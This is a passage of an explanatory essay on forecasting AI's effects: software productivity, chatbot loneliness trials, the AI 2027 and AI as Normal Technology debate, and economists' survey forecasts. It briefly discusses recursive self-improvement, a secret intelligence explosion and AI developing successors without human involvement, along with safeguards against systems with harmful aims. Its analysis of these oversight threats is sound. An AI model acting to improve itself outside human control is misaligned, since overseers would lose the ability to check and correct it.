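The slow camp uses the formula to explain why impressive coding tools have produced few extra releases. If p is about 0.4, most of the possible gain has already arrived, and even a perfect programmer would add little. Further progress requires AI to take over work such as choosing what to build, which is harder to train for because it is harder to grade automatically. Developers may also stay responsible for the result, as radiologists have. Even if a company solves all these problems, it still needs customers with time to use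 its product.

People who expect rapid change point to the high values of p in the same table. Raising p from 0.4 to 0.8 lifts the ceiling only from 1.7 to 5, but raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts the ceiling from 20 to 100. If AI takes over one stage after another, progress will look disappointing for years and then speed up sharply near the end. AI can take over a stage quickly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI tools were reviewing more of the code than people were within months of the mandate. Forecasts of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones, depend on p getting close to 1 in AI research.

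Both arguments are valid, so the small rise in releases so far gives people little reason to switch camps. But the fast camp needs separate evidence that p will keep rising, because the formula doesn't imply it. A longer time horizon on well-defined coding tasks may only mean that s has increased.

### Evidence that would separate the camps

We can roughly estimate p from the figures in Demirer and colleagues. With all the AI tools, commits rose 2.8-fold and releases 1.3-fold. If commits measure how much faster the coding went, the formula gives a p of 0.36. With autocomplete alone, the oldest tool, commits rose 1.36-fold and releases 1.10-fold, so p is 0.34. By this measure, several years of progress made AI much better at coding but barely increased the share of the work it speeds up.

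Lines of code give a different trend from commits, with p rising from 0.13 to 0.24. Commits are probably the better measure, because AI tends to write longer code. But the difference shows that any trend in p is still uncertain, and neither calculation is precise enough to settle the argument.

Later data could do so. If p stayed at 0.36, releases per developer could reach at most about 1.6 times their no-AI level, however good the coding tools became. If they reached twice that level, counting only software that people use, that would be strong evidence that AI had taken over work that people still did in early 2026. If time horizons grew another tenfold and releases per developer stayed below 1.6 times their no-AI level, the slow camp's account would look much more plausible.

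Evidence about individual stages may arrive sooner. OpenAI reports that its agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. An average over such tasks could rise just because agents got better at monitoring, so the lowest rates are more useful to follow. For example, improvement on METR's request for useful new tests of AI would be evidence of progress, since the success rate there is zero.

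Records of how developers spend their day would help most, because the work that still takes up their time is the bottleneck. Kwa has no such records for Anthropic, so he assumes that researchers there used to spend half their time coding, roughly the middle of the guesses from people he asked. Anthropic could publish the real figures from before and after AI without revealing how it trains its models. Outsiders would also need to know how many defects reach customers as human review declines. If defects don't increase, AI has taken over part of the work; otherwise, the company has only postponed it.

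## Wellbeing surveys and trials: what they can and cannot show

AI could make people's lives better or worse without changing what they earn or produce. A chatbot might keep a lonely man company, or answer a question he would otherwise have taken to a colleague. Researchers look for such effects by asking people how they feel. Most of the effects they have found are small, like those on pay in Denmark, which again raises the question of whether small effects today help predict how fast AI will change society.

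### How researchers measure wellbeing

The best-known measure is the Cantril ladder. People imagine a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best possible life for them and 0 is the worst, and say which step they are on. The polling company Gallup asks about 1,000 people in each country this question in a typical year. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) ranks countries by their average answer over three years. The United States ranks 23rd, with an average of 6.816 for 2023–2025.

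Gallup also asks whether people laughed, enjoyed themselves, or felt worried, sad or angry. Their answers depend largely on the events of the day, while their place on the ladder reflects their life circumstances. Losing a job should therefore lower a person's place on the ladder, but a pleasant conversation with a chatbot may lift their mood only for an evening.

Studies of loneliness use questionnaires with different scales, so researchers often report results in standard deviations. A fall of 0.1 standard deviations is small. It would take someone from being lonelier than 50% of people to being lonelier than about 46%.

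### Workers exposed to AI

*Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2025) uses the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same people every year, to compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI between 2000 and 2020. It found no significant harm to exposed workers' wellbeing or mental health. When exposure was measured by workers' own reports of their contact with AI, it found slightly lower satisfaction with life and work.

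The data end two years before ChatGPT came out, so the study is about an earlier kind of AI. It is reassuring about the software German firms used in the 2010s, but gives little reassurance about chatbots or agents.

*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* draws on data from more than 8,000 employees in the European Union. Those with more exposure to AI at work reported slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security. Exposure included software that allocates tasks and tracks staff, so a warehouse worker could score highly without using a chatbot. The study doesn't establish that AI caused the difference, and firms that track their staff may be worse employers in other ways.

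The Federal Reserve's survey (2026) is narrower and asks how Americans feel about their finances. In October 2025, 73% of adults said they were doing okay or living comfortably, the same share as a year earlier and below the 2021 peak of 78%. The survey also asked about generative AI at work for the first time. According to Reg Report's *Most adults said in 2025 they were doing OK financically* (2026), a quarter of workers had used it in the previous month, and 81% of them agreed it saved them time. Users were more likely to expect AI to improve their careers than to worry that it would replace them, while non-users saw fewer benefits.

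That contrast doesn't show that using AI makes workers more hopeful, because people who expect to benefit have more reason to start using it. The steady 73% isn't a test of AI's effect either, since prices, interest rates and wages all affect how people feel about their finances.

### Chatbots and loneliness

Trials can do better than surveys because researchers decide at random what each participant does. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to nine groups. Everyone had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The groups differed in whether they used text or one of two kinds of voice, and in whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

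On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but spent less time with other people. Since every group used a chatbot, the trial can't show that ChatGPT caused either change, and the researchers suggest that holidays or the season might explain them. The comparisons between groups are more reliable, but the differences were tiny. People who used voice ended up less lonely than people who used text, and people assigned personal topics ended up lonelier than those who chose their own. Neither difference was more than 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

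More worryingly, people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these differences. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, which doesn't account for someone who goes through a break-up in the second week, feels lonelier and starts chatting more. The average participant also used ChatGPT for only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user for 28, so the trial is poor evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a chatbot.

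### A trial of giving up AI

A newer trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), provides most of the missing comparison. The participants were 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and agreed to give up AI assistants. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to stop for two weeks and the other 319 to stop for one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants during these periods.

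Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also met more people in person and felt better supported. Their mood and broader psychological wellbeing did not improve significantly, and their working hours did not change significantly. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a final survey.

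Most of these participants (84%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity, not as a friend. In only about 8% of the written answers, participants said that during the two weeks they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to AI. In 42%, they reported little or no change in their social lives.

The trial is the best evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use makes people slightly lonelier, but it needs repeating. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for a fortnight may have expected to feel more sociable and answered accordingly. If abstaining had no effect, chance would produce a difference in loneliness this large about 3% of the time. That would be strong enough if loneliness had been the only outcome of interest, but the researchers had also predicted a change in mood and didn't find one. Almost 30% of the participants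 didn't answer the final survey.

The result makes it more plausible that ChatGPT contributed to the drop in socialising that Fang and colleagues saw. It does not support the idea that heavier use does more harm, since people who used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from stopping, although people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did. However, the trial only included people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out the users most attached to it.

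### Companion chatbots

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play the part of a friend or partner, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who remained heavily engaged reported lower wellbeing. Spending less time with other people accounted for most of this link.

This result fits the theory that chatbots displace friends, but it also fits the theory that losing friends leads people to chatbots. The researchers measured time with other people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Also, nearly two thirds of the original group had dropped out. If people who were doing well were more likely to drop out, the remaining sample would be less happy than Character.AI users overall.

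A randomised trial, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), found no such harm. Its 183 participants either chatted with an AI companion every day for three weeks or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. But a trial with about 90 people in each group would probably miss an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, the size that Zhao and colleagues found, so the two results are compatible.

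### Life satisfaction as a test of speed

To use wellbeing data as a guide to the speed of change, we need to know what each view predicts. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, asked economists to forecast the average US score on the Cantril ladder. The latest score was then 6.72. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The median forecasts were:

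| AI progress by 2030 | US score in 2030 | US score in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Moderate | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Rapid | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| No scenario assumed | 6.6 | 6.7 |

The forecasts for slow and rapid progress differ by only 0.2 points in either year, and some of that difference may be noise. The economists gave slow progress less than a 50% chance, yet their overall forecast for 2050 equals their forecast for slow progress.

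Ordinary changes in the score are about as large as the gap between slow and rapid AI progress. The score rose from 6.724 for 2022–2024 to 6.816 for 2023–2025, an increase of 0.09 points, or nearly half the gap. Both averages include 2023 and 2024, so the whole increase comes from replacing 2022 with 2025. If the three years count equally, Americans rated their lives about 0.28 points higher in 2025 than in 2022 (3 × 0.092), which is more than the whole gap. Some of that rise may be sampling error, because Gallup interviews so few people.

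Five yearly changes of about 0.09 in random directions would typically add up to 0.2 (0.09 × √5). Suppose, then, that the score for 2030 follows a bell curve centred on 6.7 if progress is slow and on 6.5 if it is rapid, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. If the score turns out to be exactly 6.5, the likelihood ratio in favour of rapid progress is:

e^(d² ÷ 2s²) = e^(0.2² ÷ (2 × 0.2²)) = e^0.5 ≈ 1.6

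Here d is the distance between the two centres and s is the standard deviation. Someone who considered only these two scenarios and gave rapid progress a 20% chance should raise that to about 29%. A score of 6.7 should instead lower it from 20% to about 13%. These changes are modest, even though each result exactly matches one forecast. By 2030 nobody would need the ladder to tell the scenarios apart, because they describe what AI systems can do, which researchers can test directly.

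The calculation also assumes that rapid progress would make Americans less satisfied, which is far from certain. The same economists expected rapid progress to shrink the labour force but raise the median household's income. Karger's panel of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, forecast a score of 7.0 for 2050 in every scenario. Andreessen and Amodei both expect rapid change, but Andreessen would presumably forecast a rise in life satisfaction, while Amodei's forecast of mass unemployment suggests a fall. A rise, a fall or no change in life satisfaction could therefore fit the fast view.

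The chatbot trials are also weak evidence about how fast AI will transform the economy. A finding that using ChatGPT makes people slightly lonelier in 2026 would be about equally likely whether that transformation happens by 2035 or takes until 2070.

### People whom the averages hide

A steady average can hide a lot of suffering. If unemployment reached the 10–20% that Amodei forecast, about 10 to 27 million more people would be out of work than in November 2026. That is 4 to 10% of the roughly 270 million Americans aged 16 and over. If each of them moved down one full step on the ladder, the national average would fall by only 0.04 to 0.10 points, which is at most about as much as it rose between the last two editions of the ranking. The fall would be larger if mass unemployment also hurt families and frightened people who still had jobs.

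Present effects are much harder to detect. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had raised US unemployment by 0.1 percentage points, or about 170,000 people. A Gallup sample of 1,000 would include, on average, fewer than one of them.

Averages hide large differences between generations. Helliwell and colleagues report that wellbeing scores for under-25s in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have dropped by an average of 0.86 points since 2006–2010. That is more than four times the gap between the economists' forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so chatbots can't be the main cause. But the decline makes AI's effect on young people harder to measure, because a researcher who compares their wellbeing before and after 2022 could blame AI for a trend that was already under way.

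Similarly, the Federal Reserve's overall figure held steady at 73%, but Fed Communities' *Economic Well-Being of US Households in 2025* reports that financial wellbeing declined among young, low-income and Black adults. Again, this doesn't show that AI caused the declines.

The objection that averages hide harm is therefore right about national surveys, and partly right about the trials, which may have left out the heaviest users. This is a reason to study people who lose work and heavy chatbot users separately, but it isn't evidence that AI is harming them. Researchers in Denmark, who can already link surveys to pay records, could ask people about their lives before and after they lose work in an occupation exposed to AI. A trial might ask heavy users of companion chatbots to halve their use, since many would refuse to stop altogether.

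### Acting on present effects

Evidence that AI is helping or harming people today is useful even if it doesn't predict later effects. If chatbots make people lonelier, that matters to those people whether or not AI later takes their jobs, and governments and companies can respond without agreeing on when advanced AI will arrive.

The evidence so far supports easy, reversible steps. A regular ChatGPT user who feels isolated could give up AI for two weeks, or take some questions to friends and colleagues first, and would lose little if the finding proved wrong. AI companies could randomly assign users, as Fang and colleagues did, to test whether a chatbot that sometimes suggests asking a person leaves them less lonely. A ban on general-purpose chatbots would be much harder to justify, because the measured effect on loneliness is small and Zhao and colleagues found no significant improvement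 in overall wellbeing when people stopped using them.

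## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: two forecasts and a joint statement

Most of the evidence so far fits both camps' views, partly because few forecasters have said what they expect to happen and when. Two groups have explained their views in much more detail. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at almost everything. Two weeks later the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. When members of the two groups met to find out where they disagreed, they found that they expected much the same over the next few years.

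### From automated coding to superintelligence

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024. *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with a 2021 forecast that reads like a slightly garbled history of the next four years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) agree that he got the technology right but say he got its social effects mostly wrong, which he has conceded.

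The scenario follows an invented company, OpenBrain, through three steps. First, AI automates coding. The AI 2027 team now considers this milestone reached when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. Next, AI takes over the rest of AI research, including deciding which experiments are worth running. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The last step is recursive self-improvement, in which these systems build better ones that do research even faster.

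Research also needs computing power, which AI can't produce by thinking harder, but *AI 2027* argues that better researchers get more out of the same computers. About half of AI's progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms. If that half went ten times as fast, overall progress would be five times as fast (0.5 × 10), even if computing power stopped growing. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside comparison of the two forecasts, cites the scenario's example of AI researchers who watch every experiment closely and stop the failing ones early, which frees computers for better ones.

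Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained in AXRP's *50* (2026) that its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. *Introducing AI 2027* calls the story roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which means there is about a one in five chance that events move at least that quickly. Lifland adds that a vague forecast is more likely to come true, but that a detailed one gives people specific claims to examine.

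### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to have large effects. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, their original essay, counts electricity and the internet as "normal". They mean that a technology changes society only after passing through several stages, and that progress at one stage doesn't remove the obstacles at the next. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, sets the stages out roughly as follows:

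| Stage | Example | What limits its speed | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | An AI code editor | Tools must work reliably, not just usually | Studies of time saved |
| Early use | People making simple apps with AI | Users have to learn, and errors can be dangerous | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Firms must reorganise, and laws and norms must change | Economic statistics |

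Electricity is the model for the last stage. Factory owners gained little from only replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came from redesigning factory floors so that each machine had its own motor, which took decades.

Later stages also feed back into earlier ones, because developers learn from how people use their products. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. But self-driving cars took two decades, because engineers had to see each version work on real roads before they could safely try the next. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work is more like driving than chess. A program for detecting sepsis, for instance, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of the cases when hospitals used it.

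### Where each side thinks the other goes wrong

The best objection from the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, is that AI companies can skip the slow stages. OpenAI can use its own models to improve the next ones even if hospitals are cautious about AI. The AI Futures Project points out that AI companies face little regulation, know the technology well and already use it heavily. It expects politicians and the military to adopt AI early too. It argues that even in the wider economy, the boldest users determine how fast adoption happens, and it cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

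Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a tool, or trying it, is different from reorganising work around it. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing their notes. Only 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. This is so far below 76% that the two surveys must have measured different things, so neither is much use for estimating how fast medicine is changing.

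The more important reply in *AI as Normal Technology*, about the AI companies themselves, is that AI can't remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. A more capable system still has to learn how a particular firm works, and new knowledge in medicine or economics often requires experiments on people, which societies rightly limit.

The AI Futures Project answers that these limits depend on how efficiently AI learns. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so learning to drive doesn't inherently require the twenty years spent on self-driving cars. The project sees no reason future systems should learn less from each example than people do. ChatGPT alone has hundreds of millions of conversations a day to learn from.

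This answer works well for driving but less well for medicine, because researchers who want to know whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years have to wait five years, however clever they are. AI research falls in between. Many experiments take hours or days and a computer can score the results, but the largest training runs take months. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI companies achieve recursive self-improvement. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong, because the two forecasts rest on different accounts of how technology affects society.

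### The joint statement of November 2025

In July 2025 Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, another member of the AI 2027 team, attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. Participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a statement with Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, which Asterisk published as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

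The statement relies on the concept of strong AGI, which it describes as "humans in the cloud". Such a system could learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate with others at least as well as top humans, and could do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that the result would not be normal at all if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade. In that case, Narayanan and Kapoor would consider their framework to have failed.

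The groups agreed on several expectations about this decade:

- By 2027 or 2028, a single AI system could possibly outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. This might even be true of ARC-AGI-3, a test then still to come.
- At the end of 2029, AI might still fail at a simple errand such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.
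- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Early that year the world will probably look basically as it did in 2025, with people doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently.

The AI 2027 team accepted the last point "only barely". Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date, but they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

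### What an ordinary 2028 would tell us

If two forecasts agree about the next three years, data from those years can't do much to separate them. Suppose someone in late 2025 thought AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology equally likely. The AI 2027 team thought an ordinary early 2029 only slightly more likely than not, so we might assign it a probability of 0.6 on their view and 0.98 on the AI as Normal Technology view. If early 2029 is ordinary, this person's belief in AI 2027 should fall from 50% to 38% (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.98)). AI 2027 would still be a serious possibility after more than three years of flat employment and steady wages.

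High benchmark scores would be even weaker evidence for either forecast, because both groups expected them. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks measure the wrong thing, since a system can fix isolated software bugs better than any human and still be unable to replace a software engineer. The AI 2027 team agrees that there is a gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing the job, but thinks it is smaller.

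A surprising event could be much stronger evidence for one forecast over the other. Even if both groups thought the event unlikely, one may have thought it much less likely than the other did. Several things have happened in 2026 that neither group expected so soon.

### Benchmarks and mathematics in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. In September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's new model, Astra, scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own software features for managing the model's context (the text it can work with at one time). The benchmark is not yet saturated by the lower figure, which the foundation treats as the fair comparison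 with other models. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

FrontierMath's hardest tier consists of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated. The second score comes from a corrected version of the test, which Epoch issued after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the hardest problems had been faulty and all of those had been marked as failures, the 2025 score on the sound problems would have been only about 9%.

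Both results fit the joint statement, though they came somewhat early, so they are weak evidence for either forecast. New mathematics produced by AI is harder to reconcile with the statement. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

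In late November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He also reported that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A computer can check that each step follows, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis. It is also unclear how much Alpoge contributed, which matters because the joint statement was about AI discovering new science independently.

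If these results hold up, all five forecasters were probably too cautious about mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that without giving up the rest of their argument. Mathematical research doesn't have to be tested on patients, customers or roads, and a program can often check the answer, so it is one of the subjects where they should expect AI to progress as it did in chess. A comparable run of discoveries in biology or economics would be much stronger evidence against their view.

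### How the AI 2027 team grades itself

In August, the AI 2027 team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the 16 months since publication would have covered 12 months of the story. The update also lists several misses. The scenario had China merging its AI projects and giving priority to acquiring computing power by mid-2026, and China has done neither. Leading AI companies have worse security than OpenBrain has in the scenario. The worst numerical error was about public concern, since the survey the team had chosen to measure it showed no increase in how much attention people pay to AI.

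The overall score depends on which measures they chose to include and how they chose to combine them. It is also weak evidence in the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor, because a scenario could describe models and data centres accurately up to 2026 and still be wrong about what happens once AI automates research, which is the part Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

The team's dates have moved in both directions:

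| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2028 (Kokotajlo), 2031 (Lifland) and 2031 (Larsen) |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 |
| April 2026 | Automated coding | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the update's authors expect it in 2027 |
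| November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The April 2026 entry comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Since August the forecasts have been conditional on companies going as fast as the technology allows, so a deliberate slowdown would not prove them wrong.

The newest entries come from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The change was mainly due to METR's study of Anthropic, which they interpret as meaning that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. That would put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

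They then extended several trends, including the number of tasks Anthropic delegates to AI and how much faster its staff say they work. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on data from the same company, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data came from independent sources.

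### How much to believe a surprising measurement

Suppose a speed-up of this size had a 4% chance under the fast view and a 1% chance under the slow view. The likelihood ratio is 4, so observing it should raise a 20% belief in the fast view to 50%.

That calculation assumes METR's estimate is correct. Suppose there was also a 10% chance that METR would report such a speed-up when none existed. The probability of seeing the report is then 13.6% on the fast view (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.1) and 10.9% on the slow view (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1). The ratio falls to about 1.25, and belief in the fast view should rise only from 20% to 24%. When a result is very unlikely on both views, even a modest chance of a false report makes the report much weaker evidence for one view over the other.

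METR's wide range of estimates and Anthropic's redactions are reasons to take that chance seriously. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, relays another doubt, that Anthropic's progress seems to follow its spending on computers, which is growing even faster. METR rejects that explanation.

The two updates are also hard to reconcile. In August, AI's contribution to research was further behind the scenario than most of the team's other measures. In November, a similar measure was five months ahead of the scenario. Either that contribution jumped in a few months or at least one estimate is badly wrong. Naam also finds that the tasks AI can complete 80% of the time are more than 100 times as long in the scenario as those measured inside OpenAI and Google. That would be odd if real progress were generally ahead of the scenario.

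Even some people who expect rapid progress think the update goes too far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns against plans whose success depends on whether it arrives that year.

The sensible response is to move towards the fast view, by an amount that depends on how much one trusts METR's measurement. Repeating the study at a second company, with fewer redactions, would be more useful than extrapolating again from Anthropic's figures. The team's forecast dates have moved by years within twelve months, so a government shouldn't build a plan around any one of them.

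### A measure that could separate the forecasts

The joint statement ended with a promise to develop metrics for telling the two futures apart before they arrive. A year later, no joint metrics seem to have appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early-warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. They think such abilities are necessary for large effects but not always sufficient.

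A chart that Anthropic published in September 2026 may be more useful, because the two sides draw opposite conclusions from it. It divides the company's AI research by how much of the work Claude does. In August, Claude led 26% of the work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work reached the highest level, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the ratings need an outside check.

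Lifland and colleagues extended the trend and forecast a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Narayanan expects no sudden change even if the share approaches 100%. He thinks people will still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify, and that this will limit the pace. He cites software as a precedent, since AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release products only moderately faster. He also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He suspects AI will worsen the slowdown by steering researchers towards similar ideas.

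Anthropic's research could provide a fairly clean test of the two accounts. If Claude comes to lead nearly all of it and the company's models still improve only about twice as fast as before, Narayanan's account will look much better. If the pace of improvement climbs to five or ten times the old rate as Claude's share of the research rises, the AI 2027 account will look much better. Either result could arrive well before any effect appears in employment data. The test needs regular figures on both the share and the pace, which only the companies have at present.

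### Policies that both groups support

The joint statement also lists policies that the two groups support despite their disagreement. Both think nobody has yet solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with people's values and expectations. They therefore want safeguards that would work even if a system had harmful aims, and they oppose giving current AI control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They want AI companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, governments to hire enough experts to follow the technology, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. Both also think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, because people benefit from using it and learn its weaknesses.

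These measures make sense under either forecast. An auditor who tests a model during training might catch the start of an intelligence explosion, or might only find a flaw that would have let criminals steal customers' data. The audit costs about the same in both cases, and that cost is small compared with the harm of missing an intelligence explosion.

The two groups disagree about stronger measures. Lifland and colleagues now call for AI companies to pause or greatly slow the development of the most advanced systems, followed by an international agreement. They expect other safeguards to fail once AI becomes superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor think that controlling AI doesn't require solving alignment and isn't especially hard. They warn that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in a few companies and governments, which would leave society less able to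 recover from shocks.

The two groups have moved closer on self-improvement. Both said in 2025 that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Narayanan now argues that a closed loop, in which AI develops its successors without people involved, is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. A government could start by requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI does without people, and how fast their models are improving. These reports would give the AI 2027 team a warning system and Narayanan a way to check that people remain in control, and would help settle which of them is right.

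## The Chicago Fed survey: where forecasters disagree

Two people who disagree about the economy of 2030 may disagree about how good AI will be by then, or about what very good AI would do to growth and jobs. Narayanan and the AI 2027 team disagree about both, so we can't tell from their dispute which disagreement matters more. Karger and colleagues designed their survey to separate the two, asking how likely fast AI progress is and what would happen to the economy if it happened.

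Whether forecasters disagree mainly about AI or about economics affects which evidence is worth waiting for. Tests of new models should bring their forecasts closer together if they mainly disagree about AI, but if the dispute is mainly about economics, they would still expect very different amounts of growth even after an AI system passed every test.

### Who took part and what they had to imagine

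The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour.

Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts finished the survey, and Karger and colleagues then dropped 26 who didn't meet their criteria. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of famous economists. The researchers gave extra weight to underrepresented groups, but weights can't correct for every difference between people who will spend eight hours on a survey about AI and people who won't.

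Each respondent read three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, and can cut years of research to months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory.

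AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. The descriptions covered what AI could do, not how widely it was used, and the instructions warned that regulation or habit might delay its use.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The study's AI experts, who came from AI companies and policy institutes, gave almost the same probabilities, at 38.1%, 45.9% and 16.1%. This is surprising given how often people describe the debate as one between economists and the AI industry.

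### Growth and participation

The table shows the median forecasts. Growth is the annual average over the preceding five years, and participation is the labour force participation rate.

| Forecast | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2030 | AI experts, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, no scenario assumed | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Growth, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
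| Participation, no scenario assumed | 61.0% | 58.3% | 61.3% | 59.7% |
| Participation, rapid scenario | 59.3% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |

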